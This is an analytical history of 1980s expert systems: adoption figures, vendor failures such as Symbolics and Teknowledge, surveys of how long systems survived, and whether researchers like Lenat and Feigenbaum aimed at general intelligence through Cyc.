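XCON was not typical, however. Time reported that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. In 1987 Butler Cox, which was urging its clients to adopt expert systems, still found only a few that provided substantial business benefits, although it thought hundreds or thousands were beginning to provide some.

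### IBM, Du Pont and other users

IBM put Herb Schorr, one of its computer designers, in charge of its AI projects in 1984. IBM's first expert system, DEFT, diagnosed faults in disk drives. According to Time, IBM had 50 systems running about three years later, and Schorr expected the number to double every year for the next few years.

The chemical company Du Pont preferred many small systems. Ed Mahler, who ran its AI programme, told Time that it had 200 in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. Other counts from about the same time are lower. The textbook passage Muehlhauser quotes has 100 in use and 500 in development in 1988, with estimated savings of $10 million a year. In *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), a book of case studies by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, a Du Pont executive spoke of only 70 in routine use. Feigenbaum was not a neutral observer, because he had been involved with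 two tool vendors.

These counts could all be honest, because a system might be finished but hardly used, or used by only one engineer on one computer. Harmon's industry had the same difficulty, so he gave only a rough estimate of several hundred working mid-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones.

The textbook savings figure may be an estimate, not a sum of measured savings. The same Du Pont executive said that a typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. Multiplying that saving by 100 systems gives exactly $10 million. If the figure was calculated this way, its accuracy depends on whether the typical system really saved that much.

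The number of systems also hides large differences in size. The labour that went into XCON would have been enough for Du Pont to build more than 600 systems at one person-month each. A company with 200 expert systems did not necessarily use the technology more than a company with one.

British companies had far fewer expert systems. *Expert systems in UK business*, by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, reports a survey begun for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government information technology research programme. They looked for organisations likely to have interesting experience, and approached ten companies that used or were exploring expert systems and five service companies, such as consultancies and software houses. The most experienced had 8 to 12 systems in operation, and a slightly larger group had 2 to 5. Some well-known companies had not yet put any into business use.

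Most of these systems were simple and took between three months and two years of one person's time to build. The survey was small and not meant to be representative. It left out banks because the researchers thought banks were not ready to talk. The researchers chose companies that seemed likely to be ahead, so the average large British company probably had even fewer systems. But companies were secretive about their most valuable projects, so the researchers may have seen mainly the simpler ones.

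Butler Cox had a larger sample, with 104 of its members answering a questionnaire. Thirteen percent had expert systems in operation. Another 62 percent had systems at the pilot, experimental or development stage, 15 percent were considering them, and 10 percent had done nothing. These companies paid for research on information technology, so they were probably more interested in new software than most companies.

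Suppliers reported wider use. The 20 that replied to Butler Cox claimed that customers were using their products in 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of those, leaving 900 for the other 18. These counts could easily include experiments that customers later dropped.

Harmon estimated that manufacturers accounted for 34 percent of expert system use in the United States, defence and other government agencies for 24 percent, and finance for 18 percent. He warned that the sample was small and that many applications were hard to classify. The government share matters when judging commercial success, because a defence agency does not have to show that a system pays for itself.

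Counts of published systems are more reliable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 business systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. Du Pont alone claimed 200 systems. Most companies had no reason to publish, so 440 is certainly too low. Published papers also favour successful systems, so the survey is a poor guide to how often expert systems worked.

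### The Fortune 500 claim

People often claim that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, used expert systems in their daily business. The claim has no clear origin. The closest early statement is in *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences* (Durkin, 1990), a review article by an electrical engineer. Citing Medsker and colleagues (1987), Durkin wrote that over two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 had expert-system projects under development.

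The popular claim may have begun here, but the connection is a guess. Durkin's version is also weaker, because it describes projects under development, many of which may never have reached daily use, in a group of companies twice as large. Durkin also wrote "currently" in 1990 about a figure that was three years old, and many companies would have finished or abandoned their projects by then.

The US Commerce Department gave a still higher figure in an assessment released in August 1994. According to *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995), it estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the Fortune 500 used AI "to varying degrees". The estimate covers neural networks, fuzzy logic and language systems as well as expert systems, and a company could qualify with one small program, so it doesn't show how many companies used expert systems daily. Almost ten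 years later, McKellar's trade-magazine column *Artificial intelligence* repeated the estimate as the share that used AI "in some way".

In the Butler Cox survey, the share of companies using expert systems depends on what counts as use. In 1987, 13 percent of its members had an expert system in operation. Including pilots, experiments and systems under development raises the figure to 75 percent, which is in the middle of the Commerce Department's range, and including companies that were only considering the technology raises it to 90 percent. Butler Cox's members were not the Fortune 500, and the survey was seven years older than the Commerce report. But it is the only one of these sources that separates working systems from projects, and it found nearly five companies with only a project for every company with a working system.

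## Why the expert systems business shrank and what survived

Many companies that sold expert system technology were in trouble before the technology went out of use. US vendors' product sales rose by about 19 percent in 1989, according to Cutter Information Corp., but several vendors had closed in 1987 and 1988, and others were cutting back to survive. Total sales could grow while individual sellers failed because customers were changing suppliers or doing the work themselves.

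### Symbolics and the Lisp machine

Many developers of early expert systems worked in Lisp, which ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the time. Symbolics, founded in 1980 by people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, sold single-user computers with processors designed for Lisp. Its 3600, launched in 1983, was about the size of a household refrigerator.

Symbolics could not keep its Lisp machines' speed advantage. Makers of general-purpose processors could spread their design costs over far more machines, so ordinary computers improved faster for the same money. Programmers also wrote better compilers, which translate Lisp into processor instructions. Once ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough, few customers needed a second, specialised computer. By January 1990, Harmon believed that most Lisp machines used for expert systems dated from before 1989, and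 he expected their use to fall steadily. Sun had sold about 60 percent of the Unix workstations on which companies were developing expert systems.

Symbolics tried to adapt by putting its processor on a single chip, which arrived about two years late, and selling the chip on boards that fitted inside Sun and Macintosh computers. But its managers disagreed over whether to concentrate on hardware or software, and both the founder and the chief executive lost their jobs. The company had also signed long property leases during the boom, and it lost business when the US missile defence programme, a large source of AI funding, slowed down. It went bankrupt, and by the mid-1990s the Lisp machine was finished as a commercial product. A successor company survived on service contracts, including one from the US Department of Defense that ran until 2016.

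Symbolics is a borderline case on the seller's test. Customers were still buying its machines more than five years after the 3600 went on sale, and Harmon reported that the company was profitable at the start of 1990, but it would almost certainly fail a ten-year test.

### Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and the move to mainframes

Teknowledge sold a commercial version of EMYCIN, a general-purpose tool that Stanford researchers had developed from MYCIN. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who had helped the company raise money, describes its standard demonstration as a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine for a meal. When the writer suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge replied that it lacked the resources, which the writer later thought should have been a warning about how hard the technology was to use. By 1990 the company, renamed Cimflex-Teknowledge, had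 become a software house that built expert systems for clients.

IntelliCorp's KEE was still the best-selling Lisp-based tool in 1989, and Harmon reported that it was widely considered the most capable product on the market. He expected IntelliCorp to shrink anyway, because it was "still too large for its limited niche". The company later moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a way of organising software around data and the operations on it.

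Other vendors also turned to consulting. Texas Instruments was earning far more from expert system consulting than from tools. Consulting kept companies going but limited their growth, because consultants can sell only their hours, while a vendor can sell another copy of a program at little cost. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based partly on more than twenty interviews, Phillips (1999) lists confusing products with consulting among the vendors' main mistakes. Others include relying on inexperienced managers from universities, selling general tools to customers who needed finished solutions, and failing to restrain the expectations of customers and the press. Phillips chose the industry because it had so many failures, so the list does not show whether successful software companies made the same mistakes.

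Lisp machines also fit poorly with customers' existing computers. Large companies kept much of their data on mainframes, large central computers that many employees shared. A Lisp machine served one person at a time and was separate from those systems. In 1989 companies began putting expert systems on mainframes and choosing a single tool as the company standard. They typically bought one or a few mainframe copies, then many personal-computer copies of the same tool so that developers could learn and test applications cheaply. Vendors whose tools ran only on workstations lost sales even if they had already abandoned Lisp.

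| Type of tool | US sales, 1988 | US sales, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | $11 million | $6.5 million |
| Mid-sized tools | $22.5 million | $23.5 million |
| Lisp-based tools | $20 million | $22.5 million |
| Mainframe tools | $11 million | $22 million |
| Tools for one type of problem | $3 million | $6 million |
| Total | $67.5 million | $80.5 million |

Excluding consulting, mainframe tools supplied $11 million of the $13 million increase in Harmon's table. If the higher figure for mid-sized sales in his text is correct, mainframe tools still supplied most of the increase, $11 million of $18.5 million.

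Price may have mattered less than compatibility. INPUT (1989) ranked the criteria that customers used when buying expert system products, and the ability to run on a mainframe came first while low cost came last. However, a ranking by buyers leaves out companies that never bought because the products were too expensive.

### Harmon's forecast for the 1990s

Harmon concluded from the 1989 sales that "the AI winter is over". He thought the weaker vendors were gone or failing, and that the rest would do well in 1990 and even better in 1991 and 1992. Analysts at Ovum had made a similar forecast. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues expected a second wave of growth after the decline of specialised workstations and expensive toolkits, as ordinary data-processing departments built practical applications. They forecast growth of more than 30 percent a year well into the 1990s.

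The market grew, but much more slowly than the 30 percent a year that Ovum had led vendors and their investors to expect. At that rate, the 1989 total of $104.7 million, including consulting, would have reached about $300 million in 1993. The Commerce Department put vendors' sales and licence fees that year at $150 million, which implies annual growth of about 9 percent, or 17 percent if its figure leaves out consulting. Either rate would have been respectable for ordinary business software.

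Harmon's earlier forecasts should have made his readers cautious. He had predicted that customers would buy 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but later estimated that they had bought about 4,500 and 237. He then predicted 400 mainframe sales again for 1990.

According to Software Memories, Aion outlasted the four best-known earlier expert systems vendors, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. Aion and its main rival, AICorp, both sold mainframe tools, and in early 1990 they had 185 and 125 employees respectively. The two merged to form Trinzic, which another software company, Platinum Technology, later absorbed. Aion's tool had gone on sale in 1985, so Aion is a better candidate than most vendors for commercial success, but as a private company it did not have to publish its profits.

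### Gill's survey of the first systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, examined the first wave of commercial expert systems, which companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, and gathered detailed information on each one. Most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third continued to thrive.

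A survival rate of one third over five years means owners gave up about a fifth of the remaining systems each year. The typical expert system of the period may have done worse, because many of the systems surveyed had been reported as successes, and a telephone survey would tend to miss companies that had closed or whose developers had left.

On the other hand, a system that was gone by 1992 may still have passed the working-life test. The survey would count a program used from 1984 to 1990 as abandoned, even though it ran for six years. So probably more than a third of Gill's systems lasted five years.

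Gill also examined why so many systems had short lives, and concluded that failure to meet technical or economic objectives was not the reason. The most important causes were managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The handover from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

A system could meet its economic objectives while in use and still fail the user's test. Du Pont's systems, which took a month to build, could repay their cost within a year, but a system that took several years to build would usually lose money if its owner dropped it after eighteen months, even if it worked well.

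### Management or technology

Other accounts blame the technology. According to Software Memories, the industry failed partly because large sets of rules were hard to debug and maintain. It adds that expert systems could not learn from data, and that their developers wrongly assumed the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. Doug Lenat, who spent decades building a rule-based system, told the 2018 meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum that expert systems kept running into problems because they lacked common-sense knowledge.

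These accounts conflict with Gill's less than they seem to. Losing its developers seriously hurts a company only if the system needs constant attention, as XCON clearly did, with half its rules changing every year. A former participant in that project, commenting on the Software Memories article, recalled that the program often went into an endless loop after someone added rules, and that developers spent hours finding the cause with inadequate tools. They eventually used a counter to force the rules to run in a fixed order, which gave up much of the benefit of letting the engine choose the order. If DEC had lost the people who understood all this, the cause would have been managerial under Gill's categories but technological by the Software Memories account.

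User acceptance is just as hard to classify. The same participant had seen rule-based programs for diagnosing network faults give absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their knowledge. After a few such answers, people may stop using a program, and a survey could then record this as poor acceptance.

The owners were also judging their own systems, and a manager who had championed one would probably find it easier to say that priorities had changed than that the money had been wasted. Nobody can tell from the answers how often this happened. This possible bias is a reason to treat the finding on technical and economic success as an upper estimate but not to dismiss it, because some systems did end for reasons other than technical or economic failure.

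Nokia had examples of both kinds. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) traced eight systems that Nokia's research centre had developed from 1986 onwards. They had helped build the systems and chose them for their success, so this sample is also favourable, and the people judging it had a stake in the systems.

| System | Purpose | Position by 2002 |
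|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Still in use as Design++, run by a separate company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only its graphical interface survived, with another product |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to a separate company in 1992; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Limited, mainly experimental use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Routine use until about 1997 |
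| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | Routine use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Managing technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Probably still in use at a Finnish bank |

DXCON supports Gill's view. Staff used it to configure several hundred exchanges, even though some operations took half an hour. Nokia stopped using it when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to the business. CabCon supports the critics, because its rules could not generate a wide enough range of cable designs and users found it clumsy to correct the results by hand. RFT's developers easily built a prototype containing engineers' design rules, but then had great trouble keeping the rules up to date. MATIAS, which had a few thousand rules, was also hard to check and maintain, but it remained in use.

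Other studies disagree about how much management mattered. Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson studied 130 expert systems at Du Pont. According to a summary by Nurminen and colleagues, they found that a system's success depended on the importance of the problem, but found no evidence that managerial support affected it. Most of those systems were very small and had a single developer, so they needed little from managers. Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successes with three failures and found that management support did matter. Millett and Powell studied one company and identified insufficient resources for maintenance as a main cause of failure.

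Hardware prices do not explain why many companies made so little use of expert systems. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins agreed with Ovum that specialised workstations and their American software had made "very little impact" on business applications, because companies mostly used shells that ran on personal computers. Although British companies had therefore largely avoided the expensive machines, a later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that UK organisations still made very little use of expert systems and often confined them to routine work.

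The most plausible explanation is that many early systems did their jobs but needed more upkeep than their owners were willing to pay for. Better management would have saved some of them, but owners would still have had to pay to change the rules whenever products, regulations or practices changed.

### Rules inside ordinary software

Some expert systems stayed in use after their developers moved them off the commercial products they were built on. Nokia's engineers first built NICAD, a system for designers, with IntelliCorp's KEE on a Symbolics computer. They then moved it to C and Sun workstations, and it later ran on Microsoft Windows. IntelliCorp and Symbolics lost a customer, although the designers kept using NICAD.

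Expert systems shells survived under a new name and, according to Software Memories, were essentially what people now call rules engines. Neuron Data, one of the later tool vendors, eventually came to be owned by Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score. Credit was a natural market, since American Express had used an expert system to support credit decisions and MATIAS did similar work for farm loans. Lenders calculate credit scores statistically from the records of past borrowers. Expert systems contributed the rules for what to do with a given score, such as refusing a loan or asking for more documents.

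Companies also continued to use rules for product configuration. Any company that sells complicated equipment faces the problem DEC built XCON to solve. In 1999 Phillips listed Trilogy Software, known for its sales and configuration programs, among the modern AI companies.

Consumers bought expert systems too, perhaps without knowing it. Ask Dan, a personal-computer program that helped people prepare tax returns, was on sale by 1990 as TaxCut for a list price of $79.95. Harmon remarked that nobody would buy a tax program simply because it was an expert system. People wanted one that was more powerful and easier to use than its rivals.

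Several of these survivors worked in areas where most of the rules were already written down. Tax law and farm-loan regulations existed on paper, and DEC and Nokia decided for themselves which of their parts fitted together. RFT, by contrast, depended on the judgement of experienced engineers, and its automated design rules did not survive. These are only a handful of cases, and MATIAS was not easy to maintain even though its regulations were written down. But the pattern fits the complaint in Software Memories that developers had assumed experts had ready-made rules in their heads.

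At least one specialist seller, Lenat's company Cycorp, also lasted. In 2018 it had 65 employees and licensed software that reasoned with hand-entered rules. Lenat said it had taken in about $150 million over roughly 24 years, or about $6 million a year, without outside investors. Most of the money came from government contracts until about 2011, but by 2018 it all came from large companies. If his account is accurate, Cycorp passes the seller's test, although it remained smaller than several of the vendors that failed.

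### How to score absorption

When expert systems became part of ordinary software, people stopped calling them expert systems. Harmon predicted in January 1990 that the term would soon disappear, and by December his newsletter had changed its name from *Expert Systems Strategies* to *Intelligent Software Strategies*. Phillips reported that people in the industry no longer called a program AI once it succeeded. Counting only products sold as expert systems would therefore include the failures but miss many of the successes.

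Counting every program that contains if-then rules would be just as misleading, because nearly all software contains them. A program should count if people wrote its rules, the rules are separate from the engine that applies them, and the program depends on them to do its main job. MATIAS and rules engines qualify. NICAD probably does too, although its developers compared it to a three-dimensional spreadsheet. RFT's surviving interface does not qualify, and neither does Nokia Planner, whose users mostly arranged their projects by hand.

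Once a program qualifies, renaming it doesn't affect the user's test. Sellers pass only if customers keep paying for the rules or for something that depends on them, so sales of TaxCut count, but not all of Fair Isaac's revenue does. The amounts may be modest, since the Commerce Department's figures for 1993 put ready-made systems and components inside other products at only a fifth of the value of vendors' direct sales and licences. The benefits to users could be much larger, because *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found that many systems had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or even seconds. Those savings are hard to calculate, though, once the rules are inside a bank's loan software or a tax program.

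## Whether expert systems were meant to lead to general intelligence

Nobody who bought the tax program TaxCut expected it to become generally competent, so calling it a failed attempt at general intelligence makes little sense. A method can fail at general intelligence only if its developers were aiming for it or somebody claimed the method would lead to it. Karnofsky relies on this point in his reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts as recycled hype.

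That reply draws on a study by Muehlhauser, who read or skimmed several histories of AI and read many published predictions in context in their original sources. He called the evidence on the 1980s mixed, but leaned towards the view that people were mainly enthusiastic about useful, narrow products. His case is good, although it applies better to the companies that sold expert systems than to some of the researchers behind them.

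### Muehlhauser's case for narrow aims

Expert systems grew partly out of disappointment with general systems. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be. Nils Nilsson, who wrote one of those histories, said the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because building general systems was "very hard".

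Muehlhauser also found only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of 65 predictions of human-level AI, or something like it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third. All three estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems. If hopes of human-level AI had driven the boom, its enthusiasts would probably have published more predictions.

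The count is weak evidence, however, because most researchers never publish a date. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines by 1992. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005, so the share who still believed this at the height of the boom is unknown. He also warned that the collection probably favoured forecasts its compilers could easily find.

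A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. Muehlhauser suspects that this was only a hook, since the rest of the article described how hard it was to make even simple, narrow programs work. It warned of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple working program will lead to a machine with real intelligence. Researchers who tried to take the next step usually found that the number of possibilities a program had to consider grew too fast for any computer to handle affordably.

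The same writer covered the subject again in 1984, when expert systems had become "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers, told Fortune that the systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The writer added that expert systems showed fewer signs of intelligence, such as the ability to learn, than the code-breaking programs of the Second World War.

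Both articles were written to correct exaggerated beliefs, so some people must have held them. But the fantasies described in 1984 were mostly ambitious versions of narrow products. One was a diagnostic program, built from the pooled knowledge of medical specialists, that would be better than any doctor. Such a program would be extraordinary but still limited to medicine, with no knowledge of computer orders.

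### The 1984 panel on expectations

AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" near the peak of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Drew McDermott of Yale asked whether expectations had risen too high. His worst case was that within five years the US Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would abandon its Fifth Generation project, every start-up would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought neither this nor a milder version was likely.

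The panel disagreed about what customers believed. Schank described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies. The developer thought an expert system held everything a person knew and would "be just like a person". When Schank said nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

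John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wrote the first version of XCON, said that some people had a science-fiction view of computers in general, but none of them expected a program to take over their own work within a week or two. When companies discussed a particular problem with him, he was often the one who suggested the more grandiose system.

Both anecdotes could be accurate. Companies that came to McDermott had a specific task in mind, which makes people realistic, whereas the developer only needed tenants. On this evidence, some people did believe that expert systems were already like people, but this belief was probably more common among onlookers than among companies choosing software.

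On the panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised colleagues who saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", with more rules and faster machines. He recalled that only five years earlier, AI people had talked about cloning the human mind. Schank, also on the panel, feared that researchers now expected too little. He said they had forgotten that they were supposed to be doing science, and that new students might come to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system. His complaint supports Muehlhauser's interpretation, because researchers who were using expert systems to pursue general intelligence would not have needed reminding to do science.

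### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments used grander language than software companies did. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", as Russell and Norvig put it in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. The United States responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. AI was only one part of the work in Japan and at MCC, which also included chip design and research on how people interact with computers.

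The Fifth Generation is hard to score because "intelligent" is so vague. If it meant general competence, the project failed, since no such computer appeared within the ten years. If it meant machines that could draw inferences quickly and were easier to talk to, the project was a computer engineering programme with an ambitious name, and a forecaster should judge it by the hardware and software it produced. The slogan is still evidence that a government was willing to promise intelligence in return for a decade of funding. The American response also included a project with a much more definite aim.

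### McCarthy on common sense

Researchers who did want general intelligence first had to explain what expert systems lacked. McCarthy thought they lacked common sense, by which he meant certain general facts about the world and the ability to reason with them. In a draft abstract, *What Is Common Sense and What Programs Need It* (1983), he wrote that many impressive and useful programs don't need much of it, but that "general intelligence requires it". He added that until programs had common sense, a person would have to supply it by judging whether a program was usable in a given situation.

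MYCIN's mistake over cholera illustrates this division of labour. A doctor reading its advice would presumably know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it, so MYCIN could have been useful without understanding that patients can die. By this argument, an expert system can be a good product because its user already has general competence, and selling more copies would not give the program that competence.

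McCarthy expected many practical applications, as well as general intelligence, to require common sense. He was cautious about how soon it would arrive, writing that after thirty years of research the field still had no good picture of the knowledge and reasoning ability that common sense involved.

### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

Douglas Lenat of MCC and Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped create the first expert systems, were more confident. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they argued that researchers already understood reasoning well enough and that what programs lacked was knowledge. They also argued that the success of expert systems would not lead to general intelligence without a second, much larger effort.

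Their starting point was the knowledge principle, which states that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because it has specific knowledge about that task. Their example was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum helped to build at Stanford, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. For one compound, Dendral considered fewer candidate structures each time its developers added a source of knowledge:

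| Knowledge added | Candidate structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A computer 43 million times faster could have searched the original list in the same time, but it was easier to ask chemists what they knew. One of the program's developers chose this example, and it is a favourable one, but it shows why the inference engines of the period could be so simple. The rules eliminated most of the wrong answers.

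Lenat and Feigenbaum then described three thresholds. A program first needs enough knowledge to state the problem properly. After that, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. The gains then shrink because new rules mostly cover rare cases. A program that handles almost all of those cases is a total expert. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that the same number again would take a program much of the way to total expertise. XCON passed 10,000 rules, so the estimate was too low for at least one important product, although many of XCON's rules covered new computers.

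The thresholds explain why narrow products could pay for themselves quickly and still be as brittle as MYCIN. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

The breadth hypothesis was an attempt to explain why people handle unfamiliar situations better than expert systems do. It holds that intelligent behaviour often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. For example, an engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look for leaks and breaks as in a water pipe, turn the device off and on, or remember what was wrong the last time the car broke down.

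Connecting hundreds of expert systems would not produce this breadth, because each system's developers had simplified the world differently. A factory scheduling system might treat a milling machine as a single item that is either available or not. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through the machine's base plate, a worker would see that it could still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. Neither the scheduling system nor an expert system built for another department could work this out. Both would need the everyday knowledge that people assume everyone shares, which Lenat and Feigenbaum called "consensus reality".

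They thought this knowledge was finite and surprisingly small. Three estimates each came to about a million frames, which are structured entries about one concept. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. Another, from Minsky, assumed four lasting memories per hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 over the 200,000 hours they counted before age 21. The third came from the vocabulary of a Japanese electronic dictionary project. All three depend on rough guesses about what counts as one piece of knowledge, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

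In the first of the resulting programme's three stages, people would write a large knowledge base by hand. The system would then learn faster by reading, and finally make discoveries of its own. The first two stages might take about a decade each, "culminating in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Its proponents were less confident at each step of their argument. They claimed overwhelming evidence for the knowledge principle, strong evidence for the breadth hypothesis, a moderate basis for the three stages, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete the programme in the twentieth century.

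This hedged forecast falls within the period Muehlhauser covered, but it is not one of the three he counted. The compilers may have missed it, or excluded it because human-level knowledge is not quite the same as human-level ability. Still, one of the most prominent developers of expert systems published a plan, with a schedule, for reaching something close to general competence. The claim that the 1980s boom was just about narrow products is therefore too strong, though Muehlhauser said only that it was "primarily" about them.

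Lenat and Feigenbaum did not treat expert systems as early versions of the general system they planned. They called the technology "just a local maximum", a hill that one has to leave to climb a higher one. They classed most expert systems work as engineering, because people learned little about intelligence from programs that could not surprise their developers.

### Cyc and its plan for common sense

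Lenat began to build the knowledge base in 1984 at MCC, under the name Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presented it as a solution to the two main problems of expert systems, their brittleness and the labour of writing their rules. Programs would be able to fall back on general knowledge. Developers could also add entries faster once the collection was large, by copying a similar entry and editing it. Cyc might eventually do some of the editing itself. For example, if it knew that treating an infection resembles fighting a war, it could turn a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines into a suggestion for a medical treatment.

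The developers worked through encyclopedia articles, mainly to record what the writer had assumed every reader already knew. Their first article was about coke, a fuel made from coal and used to extract metal from ore. It did not mention that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that fuel is usually used up when it releases its energy, or that a factory's products must normally be worth more than its materials. Sentences about people needed even more background. A reader who is told that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To explain why Wellington would have heard, the team wrote entries on curiosity and self-importance.

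The 1985 plan included ways to tell whether the project was working. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If they could not represent one example of each of roughly 400 types of article within a few years, they would "rethink the entire project". They expected to be close to finishing a one-volume encyclopedia after about ten years.

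The plan also included a test of the central claim, that broad knowledge would make other programs less brittle. The team would connect expert systems and other programs to Cyc and measure how much they improved. However, the plan did not specify how much improvement would count as success, and it listed Cyc still being too small as one possible explanation for seeing none. The developers could therefore have responded to a poor result by adding more knowledge rather than giving up the claim.

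### What Cyc cost and achieved

Cyc took far more labour and time than its developers had predicted. The table compares the 1987 estimate with the whole-project totals in Liu's *Cyc* (2025).

| | Estimate by Lenat and Feigenbaum | Liu's total |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | 40 years |
| Size | Under 1 million frames | 30 million rules |

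The estimate covered only the knowledge base that was supposed to bring the first large improvement, and the dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The sizes are not directly comparable either, because one frame can hold many facts. The clearest comparison is labour, which was ten times the estimate. The planners had allowed $250,000 per person-year, but the project spent about $100,000, which makes the overrun look smaller in dollars.

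Cyc did not become generally intelligent, and Liu's obituary for the project concludes that there is still no evidence that it did. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading and run its own experiments. According to a passage from Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he repeatedly forecast that this breakthrough was imminent, but it never came. Liu also criticises the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, which makes the lack of evidence less conclusive than it would be for a public project. Even so, if Cycorp had owned a system with human-level knowledge and the ability to learn, it would have had strong reasons to demonstrate it during forty years of looking for customers.

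Cyc did find practical uses. In 2016 the company Lucid was selling the technology, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described its work with the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors could type a request for patients with a particular complication after heart surgery, and the system was supposed to find suitable candidates for a clinical study and explain its choices. Lucid first had to expand the knowledge base and add a new interface. This work looks much like building an expert system, except that the developers started with a very large set of general facts.

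Lenat sometimes described a more modest aim. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he said the goal was "mental amplification", much as cars and microphones extend the body, and not the replacement of human tasks. If that were the only aim, Cyc would be a large product and its lack of general intelligence would not count against it. But the 1987 programme called for a system with human-level knowledge that would go on to make discoveries. Such a system would be general whether it helped people or replaced them.

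Cyc's failure does not show which of its assumptions was wrong. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed wholeheartedly that useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. The remaining questions were how to encode that knowledge and how to use it. Lenat's method was to write statements in logic and combine them to reach conclusions, an approach Aristotle or Leibniz would have recognised in outline. Lenat and Feigenbaum had also insisted that learning could not supply the initial knowledge, and they listed a sufficiently big neural network among wishes for a simpler world. Large language models have since acquired broad knowledge from text without a hand-written base. This is strong evidence against the claim about learning but is compatible with the breadth hypothesis.

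### Dreyfus's charge and the two projects

Long before the expert systems boom, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of mistaking early successes for first steps. He made this case mainly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the histories that treat the report as badly informed, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was sometimes careless, writing that a task was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time.

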